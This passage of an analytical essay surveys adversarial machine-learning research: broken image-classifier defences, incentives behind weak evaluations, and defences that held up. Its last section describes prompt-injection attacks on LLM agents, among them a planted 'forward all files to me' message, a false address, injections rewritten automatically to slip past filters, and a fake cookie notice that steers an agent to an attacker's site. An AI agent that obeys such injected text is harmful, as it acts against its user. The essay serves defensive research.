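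He also questions the rule itself. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images that had fooled the model, with a short list of possible labels. People mostly made the same mistakes as the model, seeing a road where the original showed a house and a mountain where it showed the sea. If a permitted change alters what people see, it is unfair to count the model's answer as an error. This is reasonable, but two selected images and a short list of labels can't establish how often permitted changes have this effect. A better test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks and let them choose from all the labels.

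The bug would have come to light sooner if someone had checked the altered images themselves. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, an altered version $x'$ is a valid attack if

$$\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq y,$$

where $i$ runs over the colour values, $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change and $f$ is the defended model. Anyone with the model and both images can check this in seconds, without trusting or even reading the attack code. The oversized changes would have failed the first condition. A defence that adds random noise complicates the second, because its answer can vary, and the two sides then have to agree how many times to run it. Attackers who publish their altered images, as well as their code, give the designers a quick way to prove them wrong.

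### A defence that kept changing

Sabre's designers could have made this check but chose not to. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports a bug in the part of their public code that measured robustness. Fixing one line cut the defence's robust accuracy to 0%. The designers responded by changing the defence and adding a component that their paper had not described. The new version contained another bug, and when Carlini changed one more line, accuracy fell below the baseline.

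He posted these results on 6 May 2024. The designers changed the defence again, and disabling one line during the attack brought robust accuracy back to 0%. By 1 July, when he posted the last version of his paper, he had broken four successive versions of the code.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* quotes the designers' reply word for word, followed by Carlini's answer. He had also sent them adversarial examples, which they refused to check. Whether the altered images are within the limit and fool the model matters much more than the attack's method, though the designers' reasons for thinking the attack unfair may be worth considering. Because the code is public, other researchers can at least repeat the attack without the designers' help.

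A patch doesn't answer the original criticism either, because the conference paper's claim was about the first version of Sabre and was false whether or not a later version works. Each revision is in effect a new defence that nobody has independently tested. Designers can also keep patching for longer than anyone is willing to keep attacking, so the last version may be unbroken only because the attacker stopped trying. Designers who want credit for a revision should describe exactly what changed, keep the old version available and test the new one with an attack designed for it.

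### A dispute without the code

Glaze makes small changes to an artist's pictures before they are posted online, meant to stop forgers from training an image generator to copy the artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested it and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They could use the original code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but Glaze had no public code and its developers were unable to share any, so the researchers ran the released Windows program as a black box.

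This didn't prevent an attack, since a forger needs only the protected pictures. One simple method adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through a program that enlarges images and fills in plausible detail. Glaze's developers had considered a version that used JPEG compression instead of noise, and claimed that Glaze resisted it. Hönig and colleagues found that replacing the compression with noise made the method highly effective.

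In early experiments by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze protected pictures much less well than its developers had reported, even before anyone tried to get around it. When asked, the developers shared the script they had used to train the image generator, which differed slightly from Hönig and colleagues' standard script in its software library, model and settings. The developers' results held with their own script but not with the other. This explained the discrepancy but also exposed a weakness in Glaze, because an artist can't choose which script a forger uses.

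An earlier public reply had led to a better test. In 2023 other researchers published an attack on Glaze called IMPRESS. Glaze's developers ran its code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the attack's evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judges, and that the attack worked poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both criticisms by hiring people to compare the images and including five contemporary artists among their ten. The developers had been right that the evidence for the attack was weak, but Hönig and colleagues concluded that the main idea of IMPRESS was sound.

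Hönig and colleagues told Glaze's developers about their results before publication. The Glaze team thanked them in a public reply on its website and confirmed that the attack removed much of the protection of version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. Hönig and colleagues, however, found version 2.0 similarly ineffective. The Glaze team also objected that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, but it had first tested the attack with its own implementation. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team updated its reply to say that the original implementation produced better images.

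A small difference in code had thus misled each side at some point. Sharing code resolved those differences, but not the disagreement that the Glaze team considers most important. The team understands Hönig and colleagues to be arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answers that virus scanners and spam filters are useful despite being imperfect. Hönig and colleagues' main conclusion is the narrower claim that these tools give a false sense of security and can't reliably protect artists. Whether weak protection helps depends partly on how artists behave when they think they are safe, which comparing more pictures won't show. The analogy with virus scanners is also flawed, because an updated scanner protects a computer from then on, while an updated Glaze does nothing for pictures that a forger has already downloaded.

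The developers released version 2.1 with changes aimed at the new attack. Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the specific attacks they describe. The developers' reply offers sample images as evidence and says that the attack's effect varies quite a bit between styles and artists. Because the developers adjusted version 2.1 to resist a known attack, its success against that attack is weak evidence that it will resist the next one.

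### Confidential answers and checkable ones

Confidentiality probably makes people more candid, because an author who admits by name that a published result depends on a mistake risks embarrassment and perhaps a formal correction. Hönig and colleagues met a related reluctance when they tried to recruit artists as judges. Most of the artists they approached didn't want to take part in a study that would show the limits of the existing tools. A few acknowledged that the attack had copied their style successfully, but too few for a statistical result.

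Arp and colleagues' survey promised anonymity and had no comparison group that answered by name, so it cannot show how much more candid the promise made respondents. Anonymity is not always necessary for candour, since AI-Guardian's designers conceded under their own names.

Because the responses are confidential, someone who wants to build on one of the 30 papers can't find out whether its authors accept that it has a flaw. Mistakes by the critics also go uncorrected. When Fort showed that an attack had exceeded its limit by up to a factor of twenty, the attackers corrected their paper. In an anonymised survey, the same objection would have appeared only as a "disagree" response.

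Anonymity therefore works better for questions of opinion, such as whether a mistake is common or easy to avoid, than for questions of fact, such as whether the authors split the data before rescaling it. A survey could ask the two kinds of question separately and invite authors to publish a signed reply on the facts next to the criticism.

Without naming anyone, researchers could also release the number of people who answered each question and a table comparing the reviewers' verdicts with the authors', pooled over all the papers. If authors mostly objected where the reviewers had found a mistake "partly present", the two sides probably disagree about how serious it is. If they objected just as often where the reviewers had found it fully present, one side has probably misunderstood what was done, which could be checked in the code.

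## Why researchers publish defences that do not last

By 2020, people who designed defences for image classifiers knew how earlier ones had failed. That year, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. The papers proposing them often argued at length, and wrongly, that the method did more than obstruct the gradient. In a blog post about those attacks, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) gave three reasons why conferences kept accepting such work: testing a defence properly is difficult, few reviewers can judge the tests, and authors who break their own defence have nothing to publish.

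### What authors risk by attacking their own work

Researchers publish defences that do not last partly out of habit. In machine learning, they usually adjust a method until it works and then report how well it works. To test a defence, they have to try just as hard to make it fail, and Carlini believes this mindset doesn't come easily to people from outside security.

Reviewers have the same difficulty, and there are too few experts among them. Carlini estimated that each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defences at a time. Imagine that 60% of the available reviewers could judge a security test, and that each paper gets four reviewers at random. The chance that a paper gets no expert is $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, so among 75 defences about two would get none. Authors can also send a rejected paper to the next conference and hope for other reviewers.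 (The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy limits this a little, because IEEE's 2026 call for papers makes authors wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper there.)

The shortage has probably got worse since 2020. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how conferences could correct their mistakes. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer.

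Carlini's third reason is that researchers who have spent six months building a defence lose the paper if they attack it seriously and succeed. He doesn't accuse anyone of planning a bad test. Strong attacks take time, nobody requires them, and a successful one produces a result that no conference wants.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Let $a$ be the chance that a conference accepts the paper with only a routine test, and $s$ the chance if the defence has survived a strong attack. Let $b$ be the chance that the strong attack breaks the defence, and $n$ the chance of publishing the broken defence as a negative result. The strong attack improves the authors' chances of a publication only if

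$$(1-b)\,s+b\,n>a.$$

The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so 25% is a reasonable value for $a$. Suppose surviving a strong attack would double a defence paper's chance of acceptance to 50%, and the attack has a 70% chance of succeeding. If negative results are unpublishable, testing the defence properly cuts the authors' chances of publishing from 25% to 15%. Testing would raise their chances only if they had better than a one in seven chance of publishing a negative result. The calculation leaves out the time the attack takes, which makes testing less attractive. It also leaves out the embarrassment of a public break later and the chance that the authors learn enough from the break to build a better defence, both of which favour testing.

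Peer review would still favour papers with weak tests even if authors ignored these incentives. If ten teams build equally good defences and one happens to test its own against a weak attack, that team will report the highest robust accuracy. Reviewers who look for an improvement on earlier work will tend to accept that paper.

### Why modest claims do badly

Carlini was most concerned about the scope of the claims. As far as he could tell, authors could get a defence accepted only by claiming that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers with much more restricted threat models that conferences never accepted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he is unusually well informed.

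If he is right, the pressure favours claims that are almost certain to be false. A defence that only stops attackers who can send a few hundred queries could be quite useful to a company that limits queries, and other researchers could test that claim. The claim that a defence stops every attacker can be refuted in many more ways.

Authors can also avoid refutation by being vague. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's criticism that InstaHide, a method for training on private data, claimed privacy "without ever saying what that means". Without a definition of privacy, no attack can count as a break. InstaHide still won second place in a Bell Labs prize.

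Some conferences have tried to make it less risky for authors to admit weaknesses in their work. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 handbook to reward authors for being open about limitations instead of punishing them. The IEEE symposium publishes a short meta-review with every accepted paper, which lists the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, and the authors may add a reply. Readers can then see if the reviewers doubted, say, the strength of an attack. But the committee writes the meta-review before publication, so it can't cover attacks that break the defence later.

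### Counting attack and defence papers

Although many published defences have failed, Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks too much and defences too little.

Zhang took 16 systematic reviews of AI security and privacy, sorted the papers they cite by main contribution, and removed duplicates. This left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The ratio was 2.10 in security venues (189 to 90) and 1.12 in AI venues (332 to 297), and it varied widely between individual conferences.

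| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
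| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |

As Zhang acknowledges, these figures cover only the papers that literature reviewers chose to cite, not everything the field produced. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers also depends heavily on which reviews are included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review, on black-box attacks, accounts for 172 of the attack papers and only five of the defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Another, on defences that come with a mathematical proof, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out only that one raises the ratio to 1.92.

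Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys, 15 of which gave a usable ratio of attack papers to defence papers. Zhang reports an average ratio of 2.15, but a few lopsided surveys have a large influence on that figure. Pooling the papers from all 15 surveys gives a ratio of 1.68. Two of the surveys, both from 2026, cover jailbreaks of language models. One cites 25 attacks and 31 defences, and the other cites 41 attacks and 8 defences.

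Some of the labels are debatable too. Zhang counts tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks, because they work by fooling a model. Their users would call them protection, and so would the developers of Glaze, which fools image generators in a similar way.

The counts indicate that attack papers are probably more common than defence papers in the reviewed literature, and clearly more common at security conferences. They can't give a reliable ratio for the field.

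### Do defences need more reward?

Zhang argues that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. Researchers can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work on many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt, without greatly reducing accuracy or speed. Every new model or interface also gives attackers something new to break, while hardening a real product may require new hardware or changes throughout the system, which few university groups can manage.

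Part of this difference is unavoidable, because supporting a security claim takes more evidence than refuting one. Zhang's argument is stronger for attacks that are presented as general but have had only weak tests, such as the membership inference attacks that Meeus and colleagues examined.

The counts fit Zhang's explanation at security conferences, but they would look the same if people with attacks preferred to submit them there. To tell the difference, someone would need the numbers of attack and defence papers submitted and rejected. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the reviews cite more defences than attacks, and all thirteen of the defences broken in 2020 came from those three conferences. Reviewers there may have demanded impressive numbers, but they evidently didn't demand tests strong enough to support them, so Carlini and Zhang can both be right.

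Zhang also presents the opposing view that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Until then, publishing more attacks is reasonable, and premature defences may mislead people who rely on them. Zhang replies that if this explained the gap, it should have closed as the field matured, but it opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but probably only because reviews take years to cover recent papers.

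The field keeps taking on new subjects, which weakens this reply. Attacks on image classifiers could be well mapped by the time language models arrived and researchers had to start again. The total across topics would then show a lasting gap between attacks and defences, even if each topic eventually balanced out. Zhang partly concedes this, accepting that some topics may still need mostly attacks, while others, such as adversarial examples, need better defences more than another attack.

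Citation counts can't show whether weak defences mislead people, because a citation counts the same whether or not the defence works. The record of broken defences is evidence on this question, and it supports the opposing view. If conferences accepted more defences without requiring better tests, they would probably get more that fail within a year or two. Zhang concludes by calling for more realistic evaluation as well as more defence research, but does not say which incentives would produce it.

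There may also be good defences that nobody publishes. Companies have reasons to keep their protections secret, while outsiders who break a product have a strong incentive to write about it. Other defences may fail to reach products because they are slow or hard to install. More papers wouldn't solve either problem, though Zhang points out that other researchers can't test or build on protections that stay inside companies.

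### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing rules, for papers that challenge published work. Machine learning conferences have no editors who can retract a paper, and nobody can force authors to withdraw one. Critics can submit to the main track, but reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised, and occasionally one is connected to it.

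Criticism published elsewhere gets less attention. A critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper on adversarial examples that it criticises. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects privacy. Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that the method was no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result being proved.

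Under the proposal, a critique would have to be rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original paper. The conference would link the two papers, and the original authors could respond. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that refutations can be wrong, and mention the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug in that attack, although Schaeffer and colleagues write that the attackers discovered their own errors. Fort's discovery is a better argument for involving the original authors than the one Schaeffer and colleagues give.

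The proposal would do less to encourage critiques of ordinary defences than of famous ones. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential its target is, so breaking a little-known defence would still earn little credit.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track and adopted something narrower the following year. *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published results, would become an official track. The organisers say a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. They also welcome studies that test a claim in new settings, which is more useful for defences than rerunning the original attack.

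NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the track as an experiment. Papers must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and they don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The work they re-examine must date from 2025 or later, which excludes most of the defences whose failures are already known. The organisers accepted only 16 papers for the December 2026 conference. Security work can at least qualify for the journal's certificate. In May, TMLR (2026) awarded one to a study that revisited a defence against malicious editing of people's photographs.

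Among security conferences, USENIX Security came closest to the proposal. For its 2026 meeting, it invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results" (USENIX, 2026). The IEEE symposium's call describes only ordinary research papers and systematic reviews, although a review may challenge long-held beliefs if the evidence is compelling.

### Credit for a defence that failed

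In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) introduced "Negative Results" as one of five paper types for its main track. This seems to remedy Carlini's third problem, because researchers who broke their own defence could now submit a paper about the failure.

Few such papers are likely to qualify. The NeurIPS 2026 reviewing guidelines set a high bar for significance and originality. The result has to contradict something many people believe, so an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped isn't enough. After so many broken defences, another failure would surprise hardly anyone. A team could meet the standard by showing why a whole family of defences must fail, but that takes far more work than breaking its own defence. For most teams, the chance of publishing the failure therefore probably remains well below the one in seven that the earlier calculation required.

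Conferences reasonably set a bar for failed defences, since they can't publish every idea that didn't work. A short public note with the code and the successful attack would often spare the next team six months, and it wouldn't need a place at a conference. Employers and funders would have to count such notes as work, though, and conferences can't make that happen by changing their submission types.

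### Attacking a defence before accepting it

A conference could have an independent tester attack each defence before accepting the paper. Neither the NeurIPS guidelines nor the IEEE symposium's call for papers requires this. Reviewers may ask for a stronger test, but the authors still run it themselves.

Language-model agents have made it affordable to test submitted defences by attacking them. At the prices that Carlini, Rando and colleagues recorded in early 2025, one attempt on each of 100 defences would cost under $400. Surviving an attempt by the agents of that time would have been weak evidence that a defence worked, but the agents would still have broken some of the defences.

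The agent also needs working code while the paper is under review. USENIX Security has moved furthest towards making this possible. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 meeting sets the artifact deadline three days after the paper deadline and about ten weeks before authors answer the reviewers. That leaves time for an attack and for the authors to check it. The IEEE symposium still only encourages authors to share artifacts for 2027.

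At NeurIPS, submitting code is optional, and the upload limit of 100 megabytes is too small for many trained models. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The handbook also forbids reviewers from giving submitted code to any language model that the conference hasn't approved. This protects authors' unpublished ideas, but it also means that reviewers can't run an attack agent on the code unless the conference provides one.

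Authors would need a fair chance to dispute an attack's result, because attackers make mistakes too. If a successful attack always meant rejection, authors would also have an incentive to submit code that is hard to run. A conference could reduce that incentive by treating a defence without working code as untested.

### Living artifacts

Attacking a defence before publication tests it only against the attacks available at that date, and better attacks will appear later. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", research code that other people keep up to date, which would make later tests easier. They argue that conference committees check individual claims but don't create a shared technical base that separate teams can use to work on the same problem.

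A living artifact would run on public research computers. Ballon says the idea comes from open-source software. Each later version links back to the original, and the record credits whoever made the changes. A common platform would also reduce the nuisance of dealing with multiple software packaging systems. Of the 97 artifacts with badges that Mirkovic and colleagues tested, 38% used more than one.

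For defences, a public record that credits researchers for their attacks may matter as much as working code. If researchers could add an attack to a defence's record, with their name and the new robust accuracy, they would get some recognition for a break too small for a paper, and anyone who looked up the defence would see the result. RobustBench already provides a public record for image classifiers, but many other kinds of defence have no equivalent.

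Living artifacts were still a proposal in 2026, presented at a workshop in May. Their main weakness is that someone has to maintain them. A defence's designers have usually moved on to another project and have little reason to keep it running so that other people can break it. Outside attackers have more reason to, but only for defences that already interest them. A paid team would probably have to do the maintenance, at least for defences that people use.

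## Which defences have lasted, and what a breakable one is worth

A few defences have held up for years despite repeated attacks. They train a model on attacks, add random noise, or limit what an AI agent can do. None of them relies on recognising an attack or hiding the gradient, and each visibly reduces accuracy, increases computing time or makes the system less useful.

### Training against the worst change

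In adversarial training, engineers attack a model throughout its training and correct its answers on the altered images. Both defences that survived the 2018 re-test of ICLR papers used it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+d,y)\Big]$$

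Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is the training error, which is high when the model gives the altered image $x+d$ the wrong label. The inner part is the attack, a search for the permitted change $d$ that raises the error most. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average of these worst errors.

Nobody can find the exact worst change, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random permitted change, takes small steps along the gradient, and returns to the nearest permitted change whenever a step goes past the limit. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. To check that they weren't missing much worse changes, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final errors were all similar, so they conjectured that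 no other gradient attack would do much better.

The strength of the attack used in training matters a lot. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that takes a single large step, it learned to resist only the narrow set of changes that attack produces, and had no robustness against a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Small networks trained against the stronger attack gave every image the same label.

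Their best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. They published the code and invited others to attack the model. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lists a robust accuracy of 47.04% for a version of the model. AutoAttack reduced this to 44.04%. Other defences in the same test lost far more. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 31.4% to zero.

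That paper's table of results also suggests that high clean accuracy is a warning sign, because defences that seemed to lose almost none of it usually turned out not to work. The table covers 25 CIFAR-10 models under the usual limit of 8. All six models with clean accuracy above 90% lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy, while 16 of the other 19 lost less than six points, if any.

Later attacks lowered the scores of adversarially trained models only slightly because the training had reduced the errors themselves. On a few images, a better attack finds harmful changes that the training attack missed, but the model stays robust on most images. A defence that only hides the gradient leaves all the errors in place. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, compared the same kind of network with and without adversarial training. Projected gradient descent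 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.25% and the adversarially trained network's to 51.59%.

Adversarial training greatly increases both the errors on unaltered images and the computation needed for training. Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which means more than two and a half times as many mistakes. Each training step needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. The adversarially trained model still fails on more than half of the images under attack, and that figure counts only changes within the chosen limit. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

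They also describe a small worst-case error as a guarantee, but their measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, like any other.

### A proof by voting

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. The best-known method for large images is randomised smoothing, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of an image with random noise added to each, and returns the most common label.

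Suppose the winning label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes over all possible noise, and every other label gets at most $p_B$. Then no change smaller than the radius $R$ can alter the result:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −2.33, so $R=0.25\times 4.65$, or about 1.16.

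The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case the vote shares allow, a shift of 0.5 reduces the winner's share from 99% to 91%, a shift of 1.0 reduces it to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, where the winner could lose. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so a cleverer attack can't get around it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest anyone can derive from the vote shares alone.

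On ImageNet, their smoothed classifiers gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Accuracy with no attack also fell, from 67% to 57% to 44%, because the extra noise that allows a larger radius makes the images harder to recognise.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. This takes 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Classifying an image with 100 copies takes 0.15 seconds but yields no useful certificate. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which at $\sigma=0.5$ is only about 1.9 even when all 100,000 votes agree.

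### What the proof leaves out

The radius measures the total size of a change, found by squaring the change to every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. But the usual pixel rule allows a change of 8 steps to every value, which gives a total size of about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a typical ImageNet image. The certificate of 1.16 in the example therefore doesn't cover the standard attack on either dataset.

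It also doesn't cover an attacker who crops the picture or puts a sticker on the object, unless the total change is that small. Each certificate depends on one kind of noise and one measure of distance. Researchers can choose others, but they have to work out a new guarantee each time. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for example, extends the method to attackers who change labels in the training data.

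A certificate also means only that the label won't change, not that it is correct. The practical version of the classifier declines to answer when the vote is close, so an attacker who stays just inside the radius can force it to decline by making the vote close.

Most certified defences are hard to use on large models. In 2019, exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, which were too small for ImageNet. Smoothing works with a network of any size, but its vote requires running the network thousands of times. That is practical for an occasional medical scan but hardly for a large language model answering millions of people.

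Finally, the proof covers the method as written, and the program may not follow it exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then fresh ones to estimate its share of the vote. A program that used the same copies for both, or added too little noise, would print certificates that the proof doesn't support. Attacking a certified model is still useful, because successful attacks inside the certified radius would almost certainly reveal a bug.

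Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, asked whether the cycle of attack and defence could end. For a two-class classifier whose boundary is straight near each image, they proved that a smoothing defence and a simple gradient attack form an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by switching methods. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the proof doesn't show whether the cycle can end for them.

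### Differential privacy as a baseline

In privacy research, the method with a proof turned out to be a strong defence even at settings where the proof guarantees nothing. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. For membership inference, it implies that

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

TPR is the attacker's chance of recognising a record that was in the training data, and FPR is the chance of mistaking another record for training data. The number $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the pixel limit) sets the strength of the guarantee, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If the FPR is 0.1%, $\varepsilon=1$ limits the TPR to about 0.27%. At $\varepsilon=8$ the calculated limit is nearly 300%, so it doesn't restrict the attacker.

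The usual way to get this guarantee is DP-SGD, a training method that caps each record's influence on every update and then adds noise. Strong guarantees require so much noise that accuracy suffers. Many researchers have therefore proposed defences without a proof, which they say protect privacy against realistic attacks with less loss of accuracy.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five methods of this kind on CIFAR-10 and found that the usual tests were flawed because they averaged over all records, used weak attacks, and compared the new defence with a poor version of DP-SGD. None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy.

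An average can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the data and nothing else. With 50,000 records, this barely changes an attack's average success rate, so the method passes the usual test. A milder form of this happens in practice. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a strong attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 models recognised 4% of the training images on average, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

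Finding the most exposed image required training 20,000 models. As a substitute that needed less computation, Aerni and colleagues planted 500 unusual images, such as mislabelled ones, in the training data of 64 models and measured the attack only on those images. They chose the images to suit each defence and adapted the attack where the standard one seemed unsuitable.

The attack recognised 72.2% of the planted images when tested on DFKD, one of the five defences. DFKD looks private because it trains its final model only on synthetic images, and it was among the best in the averaged test. Another defence, SELENA, came with a proof that its ensemble of models reveals nothing about a record when someone queries it on that record alone, but the proof doesn't account for similar records. The attack recognised 52.7% of mislabelled images that had a near-duplicate in the data, compared with 13.8%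 of those without one.

Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, ignoring its privacy guarantee. One version reached 91% accuracy with $\varepsilon$ above 100 million. The guarantee is meaningless at that setting, yet every other defence with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. A second version, with at least 88% accuracy, leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the most private of the five defences.

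The comparison may make DP-SGD look slightly better than it is. Aerni and colleagues wrote new attacks for two kinds of defence but used the standard attack on DP-SGD, because they knew of nothing better. They also used only one dataset, and DP-SGD no longer protected the most exposed images when they raised its accuracy to about 92%. Still, given this result, a new privacy defence without a proof should at least beat a well-tuned DP-SGD model of the same accuracy.

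### Limiting what an agent can do

The adaptive tests of language-model defences showed that training a model to ignore hidden instructions can't reliably stop prompt injection. Some designers therefore assume that the model will be fooled, and they limit the harm that can result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

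CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this type. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a small program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the chat messages.

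If someone has posted "forward all files to me" in the channel, the planning model never reads it, so the message can't change the plan. An attacker could still post a false address for Bob, so the interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and checks a policy before each action. A policy that allows messages only to trusted addresses would block the false address, but it would also block Bob's real one, because both come from the same untrusted channel. The user would then have to confirm the real address or loosen the policy. Much of the lost usefulness comes from conflicts like this.

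The guarantee also assumes that the policies are right and that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks each action separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as closing every security ticket before finishing. Their extension checks the whole plan in advance, but it also rejects some safe plans.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, which would seriously weaken the evidence for a filter. This matters less for CaMeL because its planning model never sees the attack, however it is worded.

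Independent tests of similar designs have given less consistent results. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite injections against ten defences, using only feedback about which attempts succeeded. Five of the defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks got past four of these five, including PIGuard, against which the attack success rate rose from zero to 28%. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use.

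However, *INFUSE* (2026) found that Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where it was measured, and did not clearly reduce attacks. A simplified imitation of CaMeL reduced usefulness less, but didn't clearly reduce attacks either. The researchers had adapted both designs to agents that type commands into a computer, and they limit their conclusion to those versions. The results are therefore weak evidence about the original systems, but they suggest that copying the general idea isn't enough.

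Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made the planning model write out every branch in advance. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

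The attacker can no longer add steps to the plan, but can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. Policies based on the source of data don't help much, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file.

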